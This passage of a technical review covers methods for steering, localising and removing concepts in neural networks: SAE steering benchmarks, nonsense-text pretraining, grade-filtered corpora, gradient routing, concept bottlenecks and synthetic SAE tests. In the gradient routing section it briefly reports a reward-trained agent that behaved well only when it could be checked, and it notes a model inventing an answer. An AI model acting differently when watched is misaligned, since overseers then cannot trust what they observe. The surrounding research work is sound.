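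Even swapping one coordinate between two ordinary representations can produce a representation outside the set they came from. Suppose the representations of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of $(r,0)$ into $(0,r)$, both of which lie on the disc's edge, gives $(r,r)$, which is $1.41r$ from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough swaps of single coordinates, this happens for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also found that difference-of-means steering, SAE reconstructions and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) all produced representations in trained language models that differed measurably from natural ones.

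Such a difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. For example, if the next layer multiplies the representation by a matrix $W$, adding a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$ doesn't change the result. But a change can also activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that receives four numbers, $h_1$ to $h_4$. Class A has the natural representations $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, and class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$. Three units process these numbers, and the network answers A if their total output is positive. One of the units computes

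$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

which is zero for all four natural representations. The difference between the class averages is $(0.5,0.5,0,-0.5)$. Adding it to $(0,0,1,0)$ gives $(0.5,0.5,1,-0.5)$, for which this unit outputs 0.5 and the other two output zero. The network now answers A, so steering appears to have worked. But it worked through a unit that no natural member of class A uses.

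The same edit can have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing context to the network. When this number is between 0.75 and 1, the steered network answers C, although no natural representation would lead to that answer. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would always see the expected answer, A.

Hidden units of this kind could explain some of the side effects in the four-factor test, but the additivity result is evidence against a large role for them. A unit that switches on only past a threshold will often respond to two edits together but to neither alone, so the combined effect will differ from the sum of the separate effects. Mueller and colleagues saw almost no such difference. Measuring selectivity at normal feature values as well as at five times the maximum would be a more direct test.

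Grant and colleagues also tried to keep edited representations within the normal range. For each swap in DAS, they averaged natural representations that already had the factor values the swap should produce, then penalised the distance between the edited representation and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering swap accuracy.

Grant and colleagues tested a modified penalty on artificial data with two known factors and ten classes. Compared with training DAS on behaviour alone, adding the penalty reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy of 99.9% rather than 99.7%. The resulting features also worked better on groups of classes absent from training. However, the method needs examples with known factor values, and it penalises both harmless and harmful divergence, which the researchers have no general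 way to tell apart.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

The four-factor test measures side effects in detail, but for only a few concepts. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) covers hundreds of concepts with a coarser measure. Its main dataset takes 500 concept descriptions from features of public Gemma-2 SAEs. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini writes responses that contain it, and the dataset pairs these with examples that do not, giving 144 training examples per concept.

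The concepts are usually unrelated to the instructions. For example, a model may have to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire* while using terms from online gambling. GPT-4o-mini rates the response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero.

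The table shows average scores on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. The concepts come from the listed layer, which is also the layer that single-layer methods edit. LoRA finetunes the model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. LoReFT trains a small edit to the representations, and ReFT-r1, which was introduced with the benchmark, restricts the edit to one direction. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues. The final row uses only features with an output score of at least 0.1.

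| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| difference of means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, all features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, selected features (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Prompting was clearly the best steering method and SAEs the worst. The difference of means steered poorly but was among the best methods in a separate test of detecting concepts in text, so again, a direction can be good for detecting a concept but bad for changing it. SAEs also did worse than simple supervised methods at detection.

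Arad and colleagues report that their selected features improve steering two- to threefold over the original benchmark results. Their own run without selection already scored well above those results, so selection itself raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The gain from selection may be smaller still, because each concept in the benchmark comes from one SAE feature. If removing a feature also removes its concept from the average, the remaining concepts may be easier.

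Several later papers changed the ranking:

- *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) adds pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the training data. It also corrects for confounding in how the benchmark chooses instructions by genre. Such a confound could lead a method to learn a style of text along with the intended concept.
- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate the changes that a prompt causes in the model's activations. Its best version outperformed prompting on the layer-20 concepts for both the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models.
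- *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all, using labels from Stack Exchange forums and Gemma-2-9B.
- *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA and 0.867 for a "shift adapter" on the 2-billion-parameter model.

The prompting result appears robust. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports that a new set of steering prompts, averaging 93 tokens, scored 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as the original set. But GPT-4o-mini both wrote the prompts and judged the results, and a judge may favour text in a familiar style. The scores of the trained methods depend heavily on tuning. For the shift adapter, a tenfold higher training rate raised the steering score from 0.851 to 0.867 but lowered the area under the curve, the benchmark's detection measure, from 0.607 to 0.571.

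A high score on this benchmark doesn't establish selective control. The relevance and fluency ratings detect serious damage, such as a model that repeats one word, but a response about gambling that is also more cheerful and less formal than the original can still get full marks. The ranking shows which methods can add a concept to an acceptable answer. Mueller and colleagues did not include prompting or finetuning in their steering test, so their results don't show whether those methods would leave tense or sentiment unchanged.

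### Better control in narrower tasks

The evidence for SAEs is more favourable in tasks where researchers know which factors matter. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied how the language model GPT-2 Small completes templated sentences with the right person's name. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The relevant factors are the two names and their order. The researchers built a supervised dictionary by averaging the model's representations for each value of each factor. They could then change a factor by subtracting the vector for its old value and adding the one for its new value.

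This dictionary gave good control over the model's answers and served as a benchmark for SAEs, whose features gave weaker control in the original comparison. In a follow-up by Makelov, SAEs trained on the task's own data came close to the supervised features, which shows that unsupervised training can find features useful for control. But the task's template fixes most of the text and only a few factors vary, so the features are much easier to find than in ordinary writing. A change in the predicted name also shows little about how the same edit would affect longer text.

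Another approach splits the neurons a network already has. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, avoid the reconstruction errors of SAEs by dividing a neuron into parts that add up exactly to the original:

1. They collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. For each of these inputs, they calculate how much every unit in the previous layer contributed to the neuron's value.
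3. They group inputs with similar contributions, on the assumption that different concepts reach the neuron through different units.
4. They make one subunit for each group and divide the neuron's incoming weights among the subunits.

Suppose a neuron has incoming weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first carries information about dogs, the second about violins, and the third is useful for both. The method could make a dog subunit with weights $(0.8,0,0.2)$ and a violin subunit with weights $(0,0.6,0.2)$. The two subunits add up to the original neuron for every input, so the network's output stays the same until someone edits a subunit. Suppressing the dog subunit then removes most of the neuron's response to dogs and keeps most of its response to violins.

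Splitting neurons into subunits preserved the 84.3% classification accuracy of the vision model DINOv2, while the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tested reduced it by between almost nothing and about 7 percentage points. The inputs that most strongly activated each subunit were also more alike than those for each original neuron. Their average similarity score was 64.9, compared with 36.2 for the original neurons and 56.9 for the best SAE.

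Bağcı and colleagues tested steering on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, using photographs from the COCO dataset. To remove a cake from a caption, they asked the model whether the image contained a cake, identified the subunits that contributed most to the answer "yes" over "no", and set them to a negative multiple of their largest value. They checked whether the new caption omitted the cake and still mentioned the other things in the original caption. At several rates of successful removal, their method preserved more of the other content than steering the original neurons or the four best SAEs from the comparison on DINOv2.

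This is closer to a test of selective control than a score for the target alone, because it measures what the caption keeps. Choosing subunits by their effect on the answer also addresses the difference between detecting a feature and controlling it. The method performs better than the alternatives tested, but it still has side effects. The large negative values may also push the model outside its normal range. Removing an object is easier to define than changing a factor such as sentiment, which has no single place in an image or a sentence.

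## Shaping training so that content is absent or kept in a known place

Steering works on a network whose training has already mixed its factors together. Researchers can also intervene earlier, by choosing what a network learns or where it stores what it learns. If a model never learns about a subject, nobody has to find and suppress the directions that encode it. If the model stores everything it learns about the subject in one reserved group of units, someone can switch those units off or turn them up. Either plan can fail if the network also learns the content from unfiltered or unlabelled text, or stores it outside the reserved units.

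### Training on grammatical nonsense

In *Learning syntax without semantics* (2026), Winston and Kolter trained small language models on text with correct grammar and no sensible content. Their method, SAMBAL, replaces the content words in ordinary sentences under constraints that keep each sentence grammatical. The resulting sentences resemble the linguists' example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

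This kind of replacement could turn "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", a sentence from the four-factor grammar, into "The portable river swallows the nervous ladders". Each new word has the same part of speech as the old one, the nouns keep their number, and the verb is still in the present tense and takes an object. The method therefore deliberately keeps the sentence's tense and active voice, but removes its positive sentiment and science topic.

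Text whose content words are replaced at random with others of the same grammatical type should teach a model grammar and little else. In ordinary text, a model can use facts about cows to predict the last word of "the cow ate the grass". If that word is instead chosen at random from 1,000 equally likely nouns, the best possible prediction gives each noun a probability of 0.001. The loss on that word is then $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ nats, and facts about cows can't reduce it. The model can still learn that a noun belongs there and that a singular subject needs a singular verb.

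This argument holds only if each word's replacement varies. If "cow" always became "river", "ate" always became "swallowed" and "grass" always became "ladder", the text would be a cipher, and a model could learn that rivers swallow ladders as easily as it learns that cows eat grass. It would still score at chance on tests in ordinary English, because it would have attached its facts to the wrong words. A chance score is therefore good evidence that the model lacks usable facts, but weaker evidence that it learned no relations between content words.

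Winston and Kolter trained one set of models on a 10-million-word corpus and another on the altered version, which is nonsense. According to their model card, *GPT-BERT (SAMBAL)* (2026), the networks have 12 layers and 384 numbers in each representation, and the two sets differ only in their corpus. The models trained on nonsense did about as well as the others on BLiMP and SyntaxGym, which test whether a model prefers grammatical to ungrammatical wording, but scored at chance on EWoK, a test of basic world knowledge.

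Another test made grammar and plausibility conflict. Such a test might compare the plausible but ungrammatical "the dogs chases the cat" with the grammatical but implausible "the dogs chase the treaty". The ordinary models preferred plausible sentences, while the models trained on nonsense preferred grammatical ones. This result is more informative than the similar BLiMP scores because it shows that the two kinds of model rely on different evidence to score sentences.

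When data were scarce, a 5-million-parameter model trained on nonsense matched a 30-million-parameter baseline trained on the same amount of text. One likely reason is that the smaller model used none of its capacity to store facts. Storing facts as well would require adding capacity later.

Winston and Kolter tested such additions with LoRA, which adds small matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They also retrained the vectors for the 8,192 pieces of the vocabulary. The models adapted quickly to a new domain with little exposure, and the model card lists adaptations to a small-domain text and to medical text from PubMed. The new content is confined to the added matrices and the retrained vectors, so anyone who keeps the original vectors can undo the adaptation completely. But Winston and Kolter chose the best version of each adapted model by its perplexity, which measures how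 well it predicts held-out text. A model can improve its perplexity on medical text by learning which words doctors use, even if it learns little medicine.

Training on structure without content does not always help. Torstensson and Holmström (2025), in *A Grammar-Based Method for Instilling Empirical Dependency Structure in LLMs*, pretrained English models on text from a formal grammar that imitates the dependencies between words in real sentences. Both this method and the simpler earlier one it builds on made the models significantly worse. SAMBAL starts from real sentences and keeps their grammatical structure, which may explain why its result differed.

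### Leaving out material above Grade 5

Another way to exclude content is to leave whole documents out. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, trained a 5-billion-parameter model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, from kindergarten to Grade 5. They selected 88 billion tokens from a large collection of educational web pages in four steps:

1. They discarded every document in which more than 5% of the words are ones that people usually learn after the age of 12.
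2. A language model judged the grade level of a sample of documents, and two classifiers learned to imitate its judgements. Having the language model judge every document would have cost about $46 million.
3. A symbol filter removed documents with notation such as integral signs. This took out only another 0.1%.
4. In the final sampling, they removed documents with terms that are much more common in material for higher grades.

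On one set of graded texts, the filter let through no advanced material but kept only about 35% of the elementary material. On another, it kept 2.48% of 6,000 advanced passages, but the researchers read these and found advanced concepts in only three. A search of the finished corpus for 126 advanced terms found matches in 0.09% of passages.

Even 0.09% of the corpus is a lot of text, about 79,000 passages if they average 1,000 tokens. The figure of three passages in 6,000 is a share of the advanced material, not of the corpus, so if the original collection held ten times as much advanced text as the whole finished corpus, 0.5% of the corpus would be advanced. The model seems to have learned little from these remnants, since it described Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces" when asked about it.

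That answer also shows a limit of removing content, since a model that lacks a fact may generate a made-up answer, as this one did, instead of indicating that the information is missing.

Li and colleagues compared LittleLearner with a model of the same size that they trained the same way on unfiltered text. The two did about equally well on elementary mathematics, but LittleLearner fell gradually further behind as grade level rose. Even with 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, it solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model. On science questions, LittleLearner's accuracy dropped sharply above Grade 5, while the unfiltered model's hardly changed.

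The researchers then tried to get past this limit in three ways:

- **Larger models.** They trained versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Size helped up to Grade 5 and a little in Grades 6 and 7, but had essentially no effect in Grade 8.
- **Further training.** They trained the model on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Elementary mathematics improved, and advanced mathematics improved only modestly. Using advanced problems in the reinforcement stage made no difference.
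- **Worked examples in the prompt.** Three examples for each type of problem shortened the model's answers and slightly improved elementary mathematics, but did nothing for advanced mathematics.

At the smallest size, LittleLearner did better than the unfiltered model on elementary mathematics, but this advantage disappeared in larger models. The 5-million-parameter result for grammatical nonsense may have the same cause. If so, leaving content out improves efficiency mainly in small networks.

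Differences between the tests may explain why LittleLearner resisted new material while the nonsense models adapted quickly. Predicting medical text is easier than solving algebra problems. LittleLearner's example solutions also stayed within Grade 5, and reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A fairer comparison would use ordinary continued training on new subjects, which Li and colleagues leave for later work.

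The filter also removes more than material above Grade 5. It restricts sentence complexity and reasoning along with knowledge, and the elementary passages it rejected were longer and had more complex vocabulary than those it kept. A study of missing knowledge that used LittleLearner would therefore also be measuring the effects of training on mostly simple prose. SAMBAL is better in this respect because it changes the words but keeps the structure of each sentence.

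### Whether form and meaning come apart

Even SAMBAL cannot remove all meaning, because grammar carries some of it. Many of the content words in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky" are invented, but Alice still gathers that somebody killed something. Language models can likewise reconstruct much of a passage whose content words are nonsense. Words such as "not", "because" and "under" have meanings, and "she" gives the subject a gender. Verb patterns carry meaning too. Most verbs that can replace "gave" in "the teacher gave the child a book", such as "sent", "offered" and "lent", also describe a transfer, so a substitution that keeps the two-object pattern will usually keep that part of the meaning.

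Learning meaning also depends on grammar. Syntactic bootstrapping is the idea that children work out a verb's meaning partly from the sentence structures around it. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) tests this idea on two kinds of small language model. Each model was trained on one of three versions of a corpus: the original, one without syntax, and one in which verbs no longer appear with the words they usually occur with. The paper concludes that language models show syntactic bootstrapping.

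*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports a related result for GPT-2 models trained on speech to children or on general British English. Disrupting the syntax of the training text harmed the learning of verb meanings. The models' knowledge of verbs was narrow, since they scored high only on test sentences from the same kind of text as their training data. Still, the two papers suggest that a model can learn most grammar from text without sensible content, but that removing grammar from the training text also makes the model lose some meaning.

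Using some grammatical constructions correctly also depends on meaning. "He can't walk, let alone run" makes sense, while "he can't run, let alone walk" does not, although both have the same form. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) found that models with about 400 million parameters can learn the meaning of such constructions, but much later in training than the form. Smaller models, and models trained on about as much language as a person hears, were still clearly better at form than meaning at the end of training. The nonsense models are small enough to have this gap anyway, so their good grammar scores are little evidence of how well they handle constructions that need both.

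How much a model needs grammar to learn meaning may depend on its size. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) trained models on artificially disrupted languages, some with broken syntax but intact meaning and others with both broken. Small models such as GPT-2 relied heavily on grammar and learned less meaning when syntax was broken. Models with billions of parameters were less sensitive to broken syntax. Experiments on small models may therefore lead researchers to overestimate how much large models need grammar.

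The two can also be far apart inside a network that learned them together. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for separate syntactic and semantic subspaces in trained language models, using sentence pairs that match in one respect and differ in the other. To score the syntactic subspace, it takes a sentence and checks how often the subspace picks out the sentence's syntactic counterpart. If this succeeds with probability $a$, and the semantic subspace finds the same counterpart with probability $b$, the selectivity is

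$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

For example, selectivity is 0.75 when $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$. The paper reports strong evidence of separation in Pythia 410M after an invertible transformation of the model's representations. But selectivity measures how separately information can be read from the representations, not whether editing them steers the model, and a flexible transformation may find a separation that the model's later layers don't use. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that someone could change meaning while keeping grammar in an ordinary model.

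### Gradient routing

Another approach trains on all the text but controls which part of the network learns from which example. Training normally works backwards from the error in the output and calculates a gradient for every activation and weight, which shows how a small change in it would affect the error. All the weights that contributed to the error then change a little. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block some of these gradients according to the label of the example. For an activation $a$ and a mask $m$, they use

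$$a'=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but passes no gradient back. The value of $a'$ is always $a$, so the network's output stays the same. The gradient that passes back through the activation is $m$ times its usual size. With $m=1$ learning proceeds normally, and with $m=0$ the example teaches nothing to the weights that feed this activation.

Suppose a network predicts a word about viruses by adding the values of a reserved unit $r$ and an ordinary unit $o$. Both values start at 0, and their sum should be 1. Examples labelled as virology update only $r$, while unlabelled examples update both units equally. If every virology example has a label, $r$ rises to 1 and $o$ stays at 0, so deleting $r$ removes everything the network learned.

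If only half of them have labels, $r$ receives about twice as much training as $o$. Learning stops when the sum reaches 1, with $r$ at 2/3 and $o$ at 1/3, and deleting $r$ leaves a third of the prediction. In general, when a share $q$ of the examples has labels, the part left behind is

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

which is about 9% for $q=0.9$. Simply discarding the labelled examples would be worse, because the unlabelled ones would eventually teach the network the whole prediction.

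Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the reserved units predict a subject well, they also reduce the error on unlabelled examples about it, so the rest of the network has less to learn. In a real network, the leak could be larger or smaller than in this calculation because units differ in how quickly they learn and how well they fit related examples.

Their first experiment used an autoencoder for handwritten digits with a code of 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that keeps the numbers small. To test for leaks, they trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder for the second half drew nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half held almost no information about them. This is a demanding test because an autoencoder trained on only five digits still produced codes good enough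 to reconstruct the other five.

For language, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and routed the word "California" to a single number in its representations at layers 6 to 18. Adding to this number made the model write about California. Although only "California" had been routed there, absorption had gathered related concepts too, and the vocabulary items that matched the number most closely included "Sacramento" but also "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida". This helps someone who wants to remove a whole subject using incomplete labels, but it makes the number a less selective control for California.

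### Deleting the reserved part

Cloud and colleagues tested removal on a 28-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove what the model learned from stories that mention trees, forests or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to the model, routed words from these stories to the added neurons, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

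When only some of the tree stories had labels, routing worked better than leaving the labelled ones out of training. It also worked better than a design with a separate expert network for tree stories. In that design, unlabelled stories never pass through the expert, so it cannot learn from them. When all the tree stories had labels, leaving them out was the method most robust to retraining on 64 tree stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers routed.

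They repeated the test on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, routing 20 virology-related words and word pieces, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they trained the model for 32 steps on general web text and then for up to 20 steps on two virology examples, to see how easily the knowledge came back. The table gives the loss at each stage. The second row leaves out the 20 routed words.

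| Test text | Before deletion | After deletion | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| virology | 2.596 | 4.283 | 2.778 |
| virology, without routed words | 2.567 | 4.205 | 2.738 |
| general web text | 2.925 | 4.864 | 2.957 |

The deletion alone raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). After further training, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text, so perplexity was about 20% higher on virology text and 3% higher on general text. The virology increase was almost as large without the 20 routed words, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

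This is evidence of localisation, but a 20% rise in perplexity is far too small to mean that the model has no knowledge of virology. Cloud and colleagues measured prediction, and did not show that the model had lost the ability to answer questions about viruses. The table also compares the model only with itself before deletion, so it leaves out any loss of ability that routing may have caused during training.

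Choosing words one at a time also blurs the boundary. The routed words include "cell", so a sentence about a prison cell would train the virology neurons. Cloud and colleagues expect some problems to need routes that depend on context. They also found the results sensitive to the choice of data, neurons and mask strengths, which makes it hard to balance forgetting against general performance. Some of the overlap may be unavoidable, because general biology includes much of what a specialist in dangerous viruses needs to know.

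The same technique can separate behaviours. In a small simulated grid, an agent could walk to a diamond or to a ghost, but researchers could see which it had reached in only some episodes. They routed those episodes to one of two expert networks and used only the diamond expert afterwards. With 5% of squares open to inspection, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with 30%. An agent trained only on rewards learned to avoid ghosts when someone could check and to walk to nearby ones otherwise. This suggests that reserving part of a network for one behaviour can be useful even with few labels, though the grid is much simpler than language and each expert had to act sensibly on its own.

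### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck keeps concepts in known places by routing part of every prediction through units named for those concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built two versions in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, one for classifying text and one for generating it.

The classifier has a layer of concept neurons between a pretrained language model and the final output. For restaurant reviews, the concepts include "overpriced" and "amazing flavors". A linear layer weights these concepts to classify each review as positive or negative, so a user can remove a concept by switching off its neuron. Switching off the "overpriced" neuron changed the classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of these as describing something as overpriced. The remaining 564 may be side effects or errors by the second model.

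This version has no unlabelled remainder, but its concept neurons can encode more than the concepts they are named after. To get target values for the neurons, Sun and colleagues measured how similar each review is to each concept, then set the target to zero for every concept associated with the wrong class. For example, if a negative review praises the lobster and complains about the price, its target for "amazing flavors" becomes zero even though the concept is present. The neuron therefore learns a mixture of the concept and the overall verdict. This correction raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, to about the level of an ordinary classifier, but some of that gain comes from this mixing.

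A model that writes text needs far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so the second version has an unsupervised layer beside the concept neurons. A final linear layer uses both to predict the next word. If the unsupervised layer also encodes sentiment, the final layer can read it from there, and turning the sentiment neuron up or down may change very little.

To stop the concept from leaking into the unsupervised layer, Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from that layer, while training the layer to make the classifier assign equal probability to every concept. They discarded the classifier after training. To test control, they set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the chosen concept. The first two datasets have two classes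 each, the news dataset has four and DBpedia has 14. The "chance" column gives the success rate expected if the neuron had no effect.

| Dataset | Chance | Success without leak training | Success with leak training | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, with leak training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 84.70 | 116.22 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 6.62 | 13.03 |
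| AG News | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 12.52 | 18.25 |
| DBpedia | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 41.50 | 37.59 |

Training against leakage clearly matters. Sun and colleagues describe control without it as close to random. That matches the results on film reviews, but on the news and DBpedia texts the success rate was still two to three times chance. Without this training, much of the control over the concept had moved to the unsupervised layer, but not all of it.

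Even with this training, some of the concept may remain in a form that a linear classifier misses. Suppose two numbers in the unsupervised layer have the same sign in positive text, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs in negative text. Each number averages zero in both kinds of text, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way can do no better than guess evenly. But the final layer could give "superb" a score of 5 times their sum, "splendid" −5 times their sum, and "dull" a constant score of 3. Converted to probabilities, these scores give "dull" about 0.001 in positive text and 0.91 in negative text. The model could therefore still write with the original sentiment. Nothing shows that this happened here, but a more flexible classifier would be a stronger test for leaks.

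Fluency was measured by perplexity, which is higher when generated text is harder for a standard language model to predict. Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews, rose by 37% on film reviews and by 46% on news, and fell slightly on DBpedia. Sun and colleagues consider such differences unimportant, since text without fluency can score around 500. That is fair as a point about fluency, but perplexity doesn't measure whether the model lost knowledge or reasoning ability. The success rate doesn't measure selectivity either, because it checks only the target.

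Steerling-8B applies a similar idea on a larger scale. Its maker describes one pathway for known concepts, another for concepts discovered during training, and a residual pathway for the rest. The residual has the same role as the unsupervised layer above, so control depends mainly on how much information about known concepts it still carries. The share of each prediction that passes through the named concepts doesn't measure this, because even a small residual can hold a two-valued factor such as sentiment. A convincing test would train a flexible classifier to predict each known concept from the residual, and would also measure how selectively the concept's own units control it.

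## Whether results on synthetic data hold for natural data

Most tests of selective control need data whose factors were set or labelled in advance. Such a test can serve as a minimum requirement for a method, or as a prediction of how well it will do on natural data.

Suppose someone trains a probe to detect tense in sentences from a synthetic grammar that forms every past tense with "-ed". A perfect score shows little about ordinary English, because the probe may have learned only to detect "-ed", in which case it will miss "went" and "saw". A poor score is more informative, because a probe that can't detect tense when one ending always marks it probably can't detect it in irregular verbs either. But this holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than natural data in other ways. For example, ordinary sentences may contain words such as "yesterday" that help indicate tense, and a probe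 that fails on synthetic sentences without them might succeed when they are present.

### Activation vectors with known features

A minimum test is especially useful for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found them. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses synthetic activation vectors instead of ones from a language model.

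Their standard model has 16,384 features, each a fixed direction of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions. The directions start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them apart. They still overlap, since there are 21 times as many features as dimensions. The cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, where 0 would be a right angle. A program then makes each vector as follows:

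1. It draws a number $g_i$ for every feature $i$ from a standard bell curve, with slight correlations between features. The feature fires if $g_i$ exceeds a threshold, which sets how often it fires. The target frequencies run from 40% of vectors for common features to 0.05% for rare ones.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength $c_i$, which averages between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 form 128 trees, with four children per parent and three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent fires at a time.
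4. It adds up the results:

$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a fixed offset. On average, 34 features are active in a vector.

The trees imitate concepts such as "golden retriever", which implies "dog", which implies "animal". The correlations imitate concepts that tend to occur together, but they are weak. The program builds them from 25 shared random factors with weights of about 0.1, so the correlation between two of the $g_i$ is typically about $0.1^2\times\sqrt{25}=0.05$. By comparison, Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science as high as 0.9 in some of their data. The benchmark is probably easier in this respect than much natural text.

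### How much the autoencoders recovered

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on 200 million vectors each. They matched each SAE feature to the true feature with the closest direction, then checked how well the SAE feature's activity predicted the true feature's. Precision is the share of the SAE feature's activations at which the true feature was also active, and recall is the share of the true feature's activations at which the SAE feature was also active. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

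The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised linear probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so a linear classifier could read nearly all of this information from the vectors. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because each one used the threshold that maximised its F1. An SAE feature counted as active at any value above zero, so even a weak response to an overlapping direction was a false positive.

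An SAE could reconstruct its inputs well without having found the true features. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the dictionary direction that best fits the input vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. Suppose its dictionary contains only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the input is a true feature with the direction $(0.8,0.6)$. The SAE takes 0.8 of the first direction and then 0.6 of the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither of the two directions it used is the true feature.

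On the benchmark, Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but did poorly at finding the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions, which makes features overlap more. Matching Pursuit's reconstruction improved while its F1 fell, and the other designs' reconstruction got worse. They could discover this only because they knew the true features and could vary the overlap.

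They also found several patterns that researchers had already seen in SAEs trained on language models:

- Matryoshka SAEs find features well but reconstruct poorly, and Matching Pursuit SAEs do the opposite.
- SAEs are worse than supervised probes at detecting concepts.
- Allowing more features to be active raises recall and lowers precision.
- Two leading designs, JumpReLU and BatchTopK, perform almost equally well.

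Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that results on the benchmark transfer to real models. The agreement is encouraging, but they knew about these patterns beforehand, and they included hierarchy and correlation partly because earlier work had shown that both cause problems for SAEs. Using the benchmark to predict a new pattern and then finding it in a language model would be stronger evidence.

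### Whether the autoencoders are at fault

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs fail mainly because of the SAEs themselves and how they are trained, rather than because language models don't represent concepts as linear directions, which is a common explanation. Their results support part of this argument. The SAEs missed some features even though all the features were linear by construction, so SAEs would need improvement even if language models represented every concept linearly.

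However, the results can't show that language models represent concepts linearly, because the synthetic vectors were built from linear directions. An SAE trained on a real model could suffer from both problems. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be linear. They suggest building synthetic models on other assumptions and comparing how SAEs behave on each, which would be a more direct test.

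The size of the SAEs complicates the argument further. They had 4,096 features for a model with 16,384, so most true features could not have an SAE feature of their own. An SAE that is too small can reduce its reconstruction error by learning mixtures of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size reasoning that SAEs for language models also have fewer features than there are true features. That makes the test more realistic, but the conditions are no longer ideal, and a failure may reflect the SAE's size as well as its design.

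Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, trained only the decoder of a 4,096-feature SAE and gave it the true feature values, so that encoder errors could not affect it. The average cosine between its directions and the matching true ones was about 0.87, against 0.78 for the best original SAE. About 0.13 of the original 0.22 shortfall from a perfect match would therefore remain even with a perfect encoder, so size and the reconstruction objective together explain more than half of the error in the directions. A later SAE of the same size reached an F1 of 0.97, which shows that they explain much less of the F1 gap.

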